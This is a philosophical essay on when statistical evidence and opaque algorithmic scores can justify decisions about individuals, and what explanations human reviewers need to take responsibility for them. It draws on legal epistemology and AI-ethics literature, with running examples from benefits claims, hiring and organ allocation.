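Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that a statistic needs a causal connection to the individual case to be good enough grounds for deciding it. In her example, a taxi forces a driver off the road at night, and six of every ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab. That share has no causal connection with the accident. A witness's report that the taxi looked red would provide one, because the taxi's colour would explain what the witness saw. A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would also provide one, because it would explain the accident. A (red) taxi hitting a parked car four blocks further on would do the same if the same drunken driver caused both crashes.

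Thomson's account gives no weight to the courier's irregular hours as such. If the courier's payslips show £400 more than the form, the caseworker has evidence about this claim, because a false entry would explain the difference. If an employer had sent out wrong pay figures that month, that would also explain an error, even before anyone found one.

A credit score predicts whether a borrower will default, so on Thomson's account the evidence for it must either be a cause of future default or share a cause with it. Missed payments can meet this test if their cause persists. A borrower who missed payments while in hospital may no longer have the problem, while one who spent the money in Las Vegas may do so again. A reviewer who accepts Thomson's account can therefore rely on missed payments only after finding out why the borrower missed them.

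Thomson wanted the causal connection because, without it, a verdict is correct only by luck. But she did not ask for certainty, and thought that people need better assurance when the possible loss from a mistake is greater. For example, if she put cold chicken in the icebox that morning, she would say that there is some there now, but if a mistake would be terrible, she should get up and look. Bolinger, in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, also suggests that the stakes of error may explain why people distrust statistics. On this view, the courier's score may justify a day's delay but be too weak to justify a refusal.

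Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, objects that some bare statistics are causally linked to what a person did. In a standard example, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard. If one of the attackers had held back, the figure would have been 98. The objection is a good one against Thomson, but it doesn't help the benefits office. The error rates in its model come from other people's old claims, so nothing the courier wrote on the new form can have affected those rates.

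Enoch and colleagues ask whether a belief is sensitive, rather than what caused it. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose someone believes that their lottery ticket lost because the odds against winning were a million to one. They would have believed this even if the ticket had won, so they don't know that it lost. If they read the winning number in a newspaper, they do know, even if the chance of a misprint makes the risk of error just as large.

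If the courier had filled in the form correctly, the hours would still have been irregular and the score would have been the same. So a caseworker who relied on the score would not know that the claim was false, even if it was. The payslips, by contrast, would most probably have matched an honest claim. Whether a score can support such knowledge depends on what goes into it. If an unreliable borrower had been reliable, a score based on their own payments would more likely have been different than one based on their postcode.

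Enoch and colleagues make a practical argument about incentives, and don't think that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. If irregular hours are enough for a refusal, they argue, the courier gains nothing by being honest. Chiao replies that nobody has shown how large this effect is, and that people also obey the law for moral and social reasons. He would rather judge a method by how often it gets the right answer over many cases, and statistics may do better by that measure.

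Martin Smith's answer uses what he calls normic support. Evidence normically supports a conclusion if it would take some special explanation for the evidence to be true and the conclusion false. If a witness saw the spectator climb the fence but the spectator had in fact paid, there must be some such explanation, such as that the witness lied or mistook one person for another. If the evidence is only statistical, no special explanation is needed, because the spectator could simply be one of the 499 who paid.

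The same is true of the courier. Twenty of every 100 flagged claims are sound, and if this is one of them, no one has to explain why. Raising the model's success rate to 99% would not change that. But if the form is right and the payslips disagree with it, someone has to find out why. Smith's test would therefore let a caseworker believe that the claim is false because of the mismatch, but not because of the score. Nor would a credit score alone justify believing that an applicant will default, though a lender can decline a risk without believing that.

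The philosopher Michael Blome-Tillmann rejects all three accounts. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, he argues that the causal and sensitivity accounts leave no room for a wrongful conviction that is nobody's fault. *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox* contains his counterexample to Smith. The dispute continues in *The Blue Bus Paradox is not about Statistics* (2026), which proposes that a frequency counts as evidence when it reflects a stable causal disposition of the person or system in question. A witness's reliability meets that standard, but a bus company's market share does not. A caseworker applying it could give some weight to the courier's own habit of reporting income wrongly, but not to the average for people with irregular hours.

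### The reply that all evidence is general

Schauer had earlier questioned whether purely individual evidence exists. In *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft book chapter, he imagines a blind passenger who testifies that the vehicle that came too close was a bus. The passenger can say this only because most vehicles that sounded like that in the past were buses. Eyesight works much the same way, though sighted people rarely notice. Liu and Liang (2020) discuss a more everyday case, in which hearing one person call another "sweetie" is evidence that they are a couple only because people who say it usually are.

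Evidence that seems individual can also be less reliable than a statistic. In an example that Schauer takes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85% of a town's taxis are green and 15% are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a taxi was blue. If the witness saw 100 taxis in those proportions, they would correctly call 12 blue taxis blue and wrongly call 17 green taxis blue. About 59% of the taxis they called blue would therefore be green, so the taxi in question was probably green.

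Chiao makes a similar comparison between two bail hearings. In one, the judge follows an algorithm that uses the defendant's age, sex and alleged offence. In the other, the judge considers similar facts along with the defendant's job, drug use and manner in court. Both decisions rely on generalisations about how people like the defendant tend to behave, but only the algorithm's have been tested.

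If Schauer is right, a caseworker may conclude from the courier's score that the claim is 80% likely to contain an error, since the figures support that. A lender may use a tested default rate in the same way. It would be a mistake to refuse to consider the score because it is statistical. We trust payslips because employers usually get them right, which is also a generalisation. If a third of payslips were wrong, the score would be the better guide.

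This is a strong argument against ignoring statistics, but it doesn't make all generalisations equally useful for deciding about one claim. Payslips usually differ between an honest and a dishonest courier, but irregular hours do not. Schauer accepts that some evidence is more particular than other evidence, though he considers this a difference of degree. It makes sense to use the score to choose which claims to open, and the payslips to decide whether to pay.

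### Being judged on one's own conduct

Many people would object to refusing the courier even if the score were extremely accurate, because the refusal would be based on what others had done. Kiviat's respondents made much the same complaint about insurers and lenders. Di Bello and colleagues mention two versions from the debate on criminal trials: that using profiles fails to treat defendants as autonomous agents, and that it unfairly exposes innocent people who fit the profile to a greater risk of conviction.

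Both apply to the courier, who can't lower the score by being careful and will face extra checks for as long as the job lasts. The objection is strongest when the decision implies wrongdoing, as a refusal for fraud does. A lender that declines an applicant isn't accusing anyone, but the applicant may still fairly complain about being refused a loan because neighbours failed to repay theirs. Scores based on the applicant's own missed payments avoid only part of this difficulty, because past conduct is not the conduct in question, and American courts generally don't allow earlier crimes as proof of a new one.

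Insisting on individual evidence can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Chiao recalls *McCleskey v. Kemp*, a 1987 US Supreme Court case. Warren McCleskey, who was facing execution in Georgia, presented statistics showing that people who killed white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than people who killed black victims. The court held, five to four, that even if the figures were sound, they did not show that any official had discriminated against McCleskey personally. If DWP's model delayed a foreign claimant's advance, the claimant would have the same difficulty. The department's totals show that the model flagged foreigners more often, but nothing in the claimant's file would prove that nationality made the difference.

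## What a reviewer must understand to answer for a decision

A claimant who cannot prove that nationality made the difference may still want somebody to answer for the decision, and the obvious person is the caseworker who made it. But caseworkers who don't know why the model flagged a claim may not fully know what they are doing when they act on the flag. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) base an argument about responsibility on this point in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

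In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, has to fill an important management post, and April, a Black woman, has applied for it. If Herbert turns her down because of her race and gender, she can blame him and perhaps take legal action. If a fully automated system turns her down for the same reason, there may be nobody to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

The argument runs as follows:

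1. When a decision may seriously wrong someone, there should be a person who can fairly take the blame for it.
2. If the decision is fully automated, there is often no such person, so a human should make it.
3. People are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing.
4. Reviewers who can't find out why a system made its recommendation are often not in that position.
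5. Reviewers therefore need an explanation of the recommendation, preferably one that gives the reasons for it.

### Why April should have someone to blame

Baum and colleagues think the prospect of blame would make Herbert more careful. They also think justice requires someone to blame, because April should be able to demand an apology and amends. They compare her with Berta, who was harmed by a natural disaster and has nobody to blame because nobody was involved. Many people helped to set up and run the system that rejected April, so it seems wrong to treat her rejection like a natural disaster.

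Perhaps April needs only someone who can state the reasons for the decision and regret them. Baum and colleagues accept that this would help, but think discrimination also calls for resentment and sanctions. They base this view on intuition and admit that it is debatable.

April could also blame the developers, or whoever bought the system, if they were careless. But so many people may have contributed that no one can say whose fault it was. Even a well-tested system can go wrong when unusual facts combine in ways nobody foresaw. Or the company may have bought the least biased system possible, which still treats a few people unfairly. April would then have a grievance even though the developers had done nothing wrong. If a person reviews the decision, everyone can identify at least one person who might be to blame.

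Being in the loop does not by itself make a person guilty when a system fails. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while a human operator was supposed to be ready to intervene. Baum and colleagues call the operator the most salient candidate for responsibility, though not the only one. A company could keep a reviewer like Herbert in the loop just to have someone to blame when its system fails. But under the third step of the argument, he is not responsible unless he could have known what he was doing.

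The argument excludes decisions with very low stakes, such as film recommendations, and some that must be made too quickly to hand over to a person, as in a self-driving car.

### What Herbert has to know

The third step is known as the epistemic condition on responsibility. To be directly responsible for an action, people must be aware, or able to become aware, of what they are doing, what will probably follow and why it matters morally. Suppose someone turns on a light and, through a chain of events nobody could have foreseen, electrocutes a neighbour. The same hand movement did both, but the person is responsible only for turning on the light.

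Herbert, likewise, knows that he is rejecting April. Suppose he does so because the system recommends it, and the recommendation results from a bias against Black women. An accreditation body has approved the system, so he has good reason to trust it. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her, because he could not have known that he was doing so. The responsibility gap therefore remains even though the company has a person review the recommendation.

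Now suppose Herbert can see which facts lowered April's rank. If race or gender is among them, he knows that following the recommendation would be discrimination. If the system used proxies, he may instead see her college, hobbies and postcode, and notice that the college is historically Black and that most people in the neighbourhood are Black too. These facts don't prove bias, but he can check for it, for example by looking at how the system ranked similar applicants from other colleges and neighbourhoods. If he rejects April without checking, he can no longer say that he had no way of knowing.

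The manager will notice the proxies only if he already knows something about the college, the neighbourhood and the way models discriminate. A manager without that knowledge might see three unremarkable facts. Baum and colleagues suggest that the blame may then belong to whoever failed to prepare the manager for the job.

### When Herbert and the system disagree

Herbert's position is worse if he has formed his own opinion. Suppose he has read the ten best applications and put April in the top three. She has more relevant experience than most, has excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. These are good but not conclusive reasons to keep considering her. The system leaves her out of its top three without explanation.

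Herbert may be right and the system may have a bug or a bias, or it may have picked up something he missed, such as that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. He sees the same ranking either way, so he can't tell whether dropping April would wrong her or keeping her would harm the company. Baum and colleagues call either choice arbitrary. Even a manager who wanted to damage the company by hiring the wrong person would not know which to choose.

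They reject the reply that such disagreements are rare. They argue that the company gains nothing from having both Herbert and the system when the two agree. The system can improve his decisions only by changing his mind, and that is when he needs to know whether to let it. This argument goes too far, because agreement between two judges who tend to make different mistakes is a reason for confidence, and a benefits office can use a model just to choose which files to open. But a reviewer who has to choose between the system's answer and their own does need to know whether to let it change their mind.

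Herbert may also be more to blame than the argument implies. In this version of the story, he knows that such systems can have hidden biases. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend doesn't know whether a car is coming, but is still to blame if there is a crash. By the same reasoning, Herbert may be responsible for taking a risk with April's career, even if he isn't responsible for discriminating against her. Unlike the driver, who could have waited, Herbert has to choose three people and has no safe option, but he may still deserve some blame.

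### Whether track records could settle it

Herbert could go with his own judgment or the system's, depending on which has been right more often. Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that this sometimes works. But they argue that the two may have equally good track records, and that a track record can be hard to establish for a task like hiring.

Some invented figures show how far this reply holds. Suppose that on questions like whether April belongs in the top three, Herbert is right 70% of the time and the system 90%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 such cases, they will disagree in 34, and the system will be right in 27 of those, or about 79%. Following the system would then not be arbitrary. If both are right 80% of the time, they will disagree in 32 cases and each will be right in 16, so their records give no reason to follow one over the other.

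The reply holds when the records are similar, but not when one is clearly better and the company knows it. The company may not know, because, like a lender, it sees results only for the people it accepted. And if Herbert always defers to the system, he won't build a record of his own to compare with the system's.

Even a clearly better record would solve only part of Herbert's problem. The 79% is an average over all disagreements. If a tenth of them concerned Black women and the system were wrong in all of those, it could still average 79% by being right in 88% of the rest. Herbert would have a good reason to follow the system but still not know whether he was discriminating against April. A track record can make his choice reasonable without meeting the epistemic condition. Whether enough proven accuracy could make explanations unnecessary is a larger question.

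### Reasons, and facts that cancel them

Baum and colleagues want explanations to give reasons, because people already use reasons to settle disagreements. They distinguish the facts that really count for or against an action from the considerations that lead someone to act, which may be mistaken. A person may eat spinach for the iron, even if it is not a good source of iron. Herbert needs to see the considerations behind the recommendation so that he can find any that are mistaken.

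Baum and colleagues use the word "reasons" loosely when they apply it to a computer. They mean any information that plays a certain role in producing the recommendation, and they don't suppose that the system is aware of it. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that asking an automated system for its reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained on you. If a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history, the applicant may still wonder why that mattered. A loan history might be a sign that someone uses credit responsibly, or it might merely correlate with being well off, which would be a less fair basis for refusing. Taylor would rather judge such systems by their outcomes.

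The loose sense of "reason" is still useful for settling a disagreement. If the system's data show less work experience for April than Herbert has counted, he can check her CV again. If the facts match, he can ask whether he and the system weighted them differently. But Taylor's objection shows that he would still not know why anyone should think these facts are good grounds for a decision.

Baum and colleagues also give an example in which Herbert and the system use the same facts in different ways. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. Both Herbert and the system disregard the Yale degree. The system counts the bribe against April as a sign of poor character, but Herbert, who has few scruples, counts it in her favour because it shows that her family is rich and well connected.

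Suppose Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. He can't tell whether the bribe merely cancelled the degree, as he thinks it should, or also counted against her. He needs to know what role each fact played and how heavily it weighed. Real systems may use thousands of facts or more, so someone would also have to select the ones that matter most. It is uncertain whether current methods can recover them.

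### Plausible as well as probable

Officials who use the power of the state have more to account for than Herbert does. Brennan-Marquez (2017), in *Plausible Cause*, imagines a "Contraband Detector" that identifies homes likely to contain illegal weapons. It uses more than 100 variables, is right 80% of the time and displays only an address. The New York police ask a judge for a warrant to search an apartment, offering only the tool's success rate in support.

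*Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* (Berman, 2020) asks the same question about a prediction that a car is carrying drugs. The prediction is 80% likely to be right, which is also the accuracy of the improved model that flagged the courier's benefit claim. American law requires "probable cause" to search the car. Berman reports that when people rather than computers produced such statistics, courts consistently found them too general to meet even the most permissive legal standards, although 80% is certainly probable in the ordinary sense.

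Brennan-Marquez argues that the police must also have a plausible theory of wrongdoing, one that would explain the facts they have observed. Plausibility and probability usually go together, but not always. In one of his examples, an 18-year-old named Evan has heart palpitations and is much lankier than his parents. He reads about Marfan's syndrome, a tissue disorder associated with long, thin limbs. He probably doesn't have it, because hardly anyone does, but it would explain what he has noticed, so he has good reason to call a doctor. The Contraband Detector, by contrast, is probably right about the apartment, but the police have observed nothing there for a theory to explain.

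Even if an explanation made searches no more accurate, it would help judges check whether the police relied on race, religion or membership of a political organisation. Relying on these would be troubling however well they predicted crime. Judges also need to compare the police's theory with the most plausible innocent explanation. In the courier's case, the caseworker and the courier would need more than a score to make this comparison. The caseworker might say that the payslips show £400 more than the form because the courier left out a week's pay. The courier might answer that the £400 was a refund for fuel, and the caseworker could then ask for the receipts.

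Brennan-Marquez would let the police cite a tool's output among their other evidence, as they cite a drug dog's reaction, if people can understand it. In his reply, *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017), Selbst found the argument about searches convincing, but not the broader claim that machines can't supply the explanations on which legal authority depends. He argued that Brennan-Marquez's imaginary detector hides flaws in the reasoning behind that claim, and that policy should start from realistic ideas about how machines work.

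Few real tools are both so accurate and so opaque. A caseworker can often find out at least which facts went into a score, but that may not be enough either. Brennan-Marquez mentions a database that links unusually high electricity use to drug manufacturing. Everyone can see what the prediction is based on, but there are too few facts to judge how well it fits a particular household.

### Why these criteria

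In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal agency responsible.

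Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, points out that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father and would not have known that a red score might be grounds for a complaint. Similarly, someone who learns that an employer rejected them for a poor credit score may not know that the employer was using the score as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. Vredenburgh therefore argues that powerful institutions which people can't avoid should tell them the rule behind a decision and the main reasons for that rule. She calls this a normative explanation. People need it to challenge unfair decisions and to have a say in what the rules should be.

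Unlike Baum and colleagues, Vredenburgh thinks that people can usually hold an institution to account without knowing the motivating reasons behind a particular decision. Her example is an Australian government system that looked for overpaid benefits by assuming that people earned the same amount every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in half a year and nothing in the other half. The system would treat them as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, and anyone who knows the rule can see that this is wrong for the fortnights in which they had no work and rightly claimed benefits.

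The two accounts suit different mistakes. The Australian rule was wrong for everyone with uneven earnings, so publishing it helped. A rule such as "prefer applicants who are likely to stay" may be sensible, but Herbert can't learn from it whether the system has misjudged April. He needs the reasons for the rule and the reasons for her rank. The accounts also have different audiences. Vredenburgh is describing what institutions owe to the people they affect, and she keeps the requirement modest so that institutions can meet it. An employer could tell Herbert more than it tells every applicant. Cheon (2025) also separates these audiences in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, where explanations give the people affected a basis for trust and support the autonomy of the people who decide.

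In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) deny that people have a right to an explanation in most cases, including for specific bureaucratic decisions. If they are right, April may have no right to know why she was rejected. Herbert would still need to know why, because he has to decide whether to reject her.

### If the good reasons are known, why not program them?

Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that the demand for explanations defeats itself. Suppose a loan officer learns that a model rejected an applicant because of a high ratio of debt to income. The explanation helps only if the officer can judge whether the ratio was high enough to justify a refusal. But if people already know which considerations are acceptable, Robbins argues, they can write them into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning.

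But a reviewer can know which facts may count without knowing how much they should count. A lender may be sure that debts, income and past payments are all fair to consider, and have no idea how to weigh them against one another. Machine learning can estimate the weights from old loans, and the officer can still object if one of them looks absurd. However, approving the facts one at a time isn't enough, because April's strengths counted against her in combination even though each was a point in her favour.

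People can also recognise a bad reason they would never have thought to list. Nobody would write a rule against a particular mix of college, hobbies and postcode, but Herbert may see what is wrong with it when it turns up. Brennan-Marquez makes a similar point about judges, who can't be sure in advance which values a case will involve. Reviewers can learn that an unfamiliar reason is a good one, too. If Herbert reads that people like April tend to leave early, he can check the company's staff records and ask about her plans.

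These answers don't work for a pattern like the melon rule, which a loan officer won't recognise as either a good reason or a bad one. Robbins's objection is therefore strongest for unfamiliar patterns, where the models are most useful. Someone would have to investigate the pattern before an explanation that mentioned it could help the officer.

Robbins concludes that if a decision requires an explanation, an opaque model should not make it. Many decisions don't require one. When a bank's model blocks a card payment that looks fraudulent, for example, he sees no need for an explanation, because the customer can confirm the payment. Benefit claims are different, because claimants can't release a blocked payment themselves.

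Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, is less restrictive. He allows people to use an opaque system along the way as long as they can explain the final decision without referring to that system. He would avoid systems that largely make the decision and leave a human to check the output. Herbert's system is of this kind, because its ranking is almost the shortlist he has to draw up. A system that pointed out experience he had overlooked in a CV would be better, because he could then read the CV and give that experience as his own reason. DWP comes close to this by hiding the score from its staff.

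### What the reviewer would need to know

Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, sets some practical conditions for a human in the loop. The reviewer must know the system well enough to understand its proposals, be able to weigh the moral and legal aspects of each decision, and have enough time to do so. Buddeberg thinks it is often unclear whether organisations could find and deploy such people. If nobody understands how a system reached a result, the reviewer can't justify the result and can at best explain why the organisation uses the system.

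She still holds that people are responsible and that they owe reasons, some of them jointly, to everyone their actions affect. She draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people share a duty to discover and discuss the problems that arise from what they do together. She also cites Iris Marion Young's warning that when responsibility means only individual liability, people can excuse themselves by pleading ignorance or powerlessness, or by hiding behind their employers.

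Herbert pleads ignorance, saying he could not have known. On Buddeberg's account, he, the company, the developers and the accreditation body would have to find out together whether the system is biased. April would still not have the one person to be angry with that Baum and colleagues wanted her to have, but people could do something about a system that wrongs her even though nobody was careless.

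For the decision about April to be one that Herbert could justify to her, he would need to know the following:

| Question | What a reviewer needs to know | What Herbert would need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| How did the model reach this score? | Which facts counted, for or against, how heavily, and which facts cancelled others; whether the data were correct | Whether April's college and postcode lowered her rank, or a combination of her strengths did |
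| Why does the pattern hold in the world? | What produces the correlation, how the records came about, and whether the cause still operates | Whether people with her strengths really leave early, and whether that is because the company pays them badly |
| Does the pattern fit this person? | What the model left out, and whether another account fits the person's circumstances better | What April plans to do, and why she left her earlier jobs |
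| Is it a permissible ground for treating them this way? | The rule and the reasons for it; whether any fact is a proxy for a protected characteristic; what the law allows | Whether the postcode is standing in for race, and whether it is fair to reject people because they might find something better |

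## Whether proven accuracy can replace an explanation

Herbert would have a lot to find out, but doctors often manage with much less. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to steady people's moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients accept these drugs because they work. If results can justify using a drug that nobody fully understands, perhaps a good enough record of accuracy can justify using a score.

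### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London makes this case for medical AI, in an argument that Buijsman later set out to answer. He contrasts medicine with bridge building. Engineers understand loads and materials well enough to predict whether a bridge will stand, so it is fair to expect them to explain their designs. Doctors' theories are often incomplete and sometimes wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they thought this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it didn't. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped early because more of them were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. In both cases, a doctor who acted on a plausible explanation would have harmed patients.

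Doctors' own judgement is no easier to inspect. The patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trials, so doctors have to estimate how age or a second illness will change a drug's effect, using associations they may be unable to put into words. If a hospital chooses a simpler model over a more accurate one, it will miss some diseases it could have caught. London calls a general preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice".

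In return, London demands a lot of evidence. Developers should specify the exact task a system is for, as a drug's label names the condition it treats. They should test it on several sets of data from different settings and find out where it becomes inaccurate. Before doctors rely on it, a trial should compare patient outcomes with the system and under ordinary care, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards. Few scores used in offices have a record like this. Even a perfect record for DWP's advances model would show only that staff agreed with it.

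On London's view, the mistake in the asthma case would have been to use the model for a task nobody had tested it on. A readable model can even encourage this mistake, because people take its associations for causes. This is a fair point, but testing the hospital's plan properly would have meant sending some patients with asthma home. The readable rule let the doctors see the danger without that trial.

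### Reliability as a reason to believe

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue more generally that people may believe an algorithm's results if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. In their example, an imaginary system named dose-AI calculates doses of chemotherapy. If the system is reliable, medical staff can justifiably believe that a dose is right without knowing how the system arrived at it.

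They also doubt that showing how the system works would give the staff a better reason. In practice, this usually means using a second algorithm to explain the first. To rely on that explanation, a doctor would have to know it was accurate, and the second algorithm may be just as opaque. Eventually, the doctor has to trust something because of its record.

Four kinds of evidence can show that a system is reliable. Developers can compare its answers with known solutions and experimental data, check whether a result depends on an arbitrary simplification in the model, and look at the successes and failures of earlier systems. Experts can also judge the system and its results, which Durán and Jongsma consider especially important in medicine. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from pictures of their faces. It might do well in a technical test, but experts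 could rule it out because they know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of crime. They could not dismiss the melon rule so easily, because people can't see how melon would be connected to debt but don't know that it isn't.

This view may still require transparency. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that the paper first says reliability does not require transparency, but later calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for reliability.

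### Are people any easier to explain?

A loan officer may make up their mind in the first few seconds. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, quote a researcher who says that a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than "an unshaven, dishevelled bloke". The officer would presumably give other reasons for refusing the second applicant, and might sincerely believe them. Yet in 2018 a House of Lords committee wanted to keep AI out of decisions with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it could produce "a full and satisfactory explanation", which nobody asks of the loan officer.

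Zerilli and colleagues call this a double standard. To explain why Mary stays in on a Saturday night, it is enough to say that she overspent last week and is saving for a home. An account of her brain cells would be useless even if someone could provide it. They would ask a machine for the same kind of explanation, one that gives the few factors that mattered most in the terms people use to discuss actions. Elsewhere, Zerilli classes humans with deep neural networks as systems whose workings nobody can follow step by step. People may miss the resemblance because they overrate how well they understand one another. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think we wrongly believe that we understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones.

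In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill breaks the argument into two premises in order to oppose it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, rejects the first premise. That premise rests partly on experiments that seem to show that human reasons are worthless as explanations. People chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly swapped the pictures before asking them to justify their choice. Most did not notice, and sincerely gave reasons for choosing the face they had turned down. But when the experimenters offered the same pair again later, these people kept choosing the face they had defended. In a similar study about policy statements, people's new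 opinions lasted at least a week, especially if they had given reasons for them.

A reason that is false about an earlier decision can become true of later ones. Suppose Herbert falsely tells April that he rejected her because she had too little experience. He knows his colleagues will call him inconsistent if he then shortlists somebody with less, so he has a motive to apply the standard he stated. A tool that explains a model's output has no such effect on the model. In one of Peters's examples, a tool reports that a model predicted reoffending from a person's age when it had used ethnicity. The report will be just as wrong about the next person unless a programmer notices and corrects the error.

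This shows that people's reasons can be worth having even when they don't accurately describe how a decision was made, but it doesn't show that the reasons are good. Someone who invents an excuse and then sticks to it is predictable but may still be unfair. The pressure to be consistent also depends on other people comparing the decisions, and no one may ever compare Herbert's rejections. Peters mentions a related reply from Jocelyn Maclure, who argues that institutions such as courts make up for the limits of individual minds.

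People can also answer questions. The courier can ask the caseworker whether the fuel receipts settle the matter, and keep asking questions if they don't. Their exchange can correct the decision even if the caseworker doesn't know what first made the claim look suspicious.

The second premise is doubtful as well. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that two kinds of situation call for a higher standard of transparency for algorithms than for people. Scale seems a good reason for a higher standard, because a prejudiced loan officer affects the people who come to one desk, while a lender can apply the same model to every applicant in the country. On the other hand, a lender can test a model by running one application through it a thousand times with small changes, which would be impractical with a loan officer. Zerilli and colleagues add that unrepresentative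 data is easier to correct than a lifetime of prejudice.

Their argument works against anyone who insists on seeing all of a machine's workings. It doesn't help a caseworker who has only a score, because a score doesn't come with even a short reason like Mary could give.

### Justifying a decision that nobody can explain

Perhaps the caseworker does not need the model's reasons, as long as there are good reasons for the decision. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) defend this view with two medical cases loosely based on real systems. In the first, a model estimates when a patient will die. A doctor who explained how the model arrived at the estimate would still have to decide whether to tell the patient, which depends on the patient's dignity and autonomy. In the second, a model decides who will receive the few organs available for transplant, and the important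 question is whether the resulting distribution is fair.

Like Baum and colleagues, Babic and colleagues distinguish the reasons that move people to act from the reasons that count in favour of an action. They imagine John, who fears he has a disease that spreads through blood and donates blood because the donation service will test it. That explains what he did but does not justify it, since he could have seen his doctor without putting anyone else at risk. Babic and colleagues think that explanation tools are supposed to provide the first kind of reason but fail to, so organisations should provide the second kind. They compare this to an appeal in an American court, where the judges assess whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and don't investigate what really moved the trial judge.

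Tom, for example, wants to know why he is so low in the queue for a kidney. To justify his position, the hospital would compare him with the other patients on need, chance of a successful transplant and expected years of good health. It might also hold that race must never count, whatever the consequences. Suppose the queue contains 50 healthy Black patients in their twenties and 50 white patients in their fifties who are in poor health. The model puts all the white patients first, and Tom, who is Black, is number 57. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this, and nobody needs to know how the model works to reach that conclusion. They hold that people can trust a model they don't understand if it is reliable and its results are justifiable.

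Another of their examples shows what this leaves out. They imagine a simple, transparent and otherwise fair model for allocating organs that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. People who understood the model would trust it less, so understanding does not guarantee trust. People who did not understand it would keep trusting it when they shouldn't, because so few patients drive red sports cars that the overall distribution would look fine.

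The comparison with appeals is also incomplete, because an appeal judge can read the trial judge's opinion, while Tom has only the number 57. If the hospital writes down reasons afterwards, they may be respectable but different from what the model based the ranking on. Babic and colleagues could reply that Tom has lost nothing if he belongs at 57 anyway. But to know that he does, the hospital would have to work out roughly where he belongs without relying on the model. Their approach is therefore better at showing that a queue is indefensible than at justifying one patient's place in it.

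### What happens after the model gives its answer

Buijsman is willing to judge a system by its results, as London does, but points out that the results depend on more than the model. A person usually makes the decision after seeing the model's output, and may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. A more accurate model can therefore lead to worse decisions.

Explanations also help people correct mistakes later. Someone who disputes the facts behind a decision needs to see the data, but someone who disputes only the conclusion needs to know how the organisation reached it from those facts, which accuracy figures don't show. The organisation also needs to know this if it wants to prevent the next mistake. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and it is easy to guess why. The causes of most errors are less obvious, and engineers who can't find them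 may have little choice but to retrain the model on different data without knowing whether that will fix the problem.

Buijsman concedes that his argument doesn't count against using an opaque system if that system still produces better results. He also admits that the evidence that explanations improve decisions is limited, and that the explanations now available often make little difference. His argument is therefore a reason to want good explanations, but reviewers may not be able to get them.

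The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the trials that London wants would compare patients' health and not just the accuracy of the outputs. If doctors misused an accurate system, their patients would do worse and the trial would show it. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* adds that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and a system can't help patients if doctors don't use it. A trial could easily miss the value of correcting mistakes over many years, since most trials are much shorter.

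### What an average leaves out

The imagined benefits office's model is 91% accurate, while one that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate. Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed error and a wrongly flagged claimant, so someone has to decide whether the two are equally bad before the figure is meaningful.

A model can also be accurate on average but hardly work for one group. Zerilli and colleagues mention face recognition systems, trained mostly on white faces, that might reject Asian people's passport photos because the software wrongly classifies their eyes as closed. Speech recognition has been less accurate for women than for men. Suppose a hospital's system is right for 95% of 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have a rare condition. It could be right for 9,400 of the other 9,800 but only 100 of the 200, which is no better than chance.

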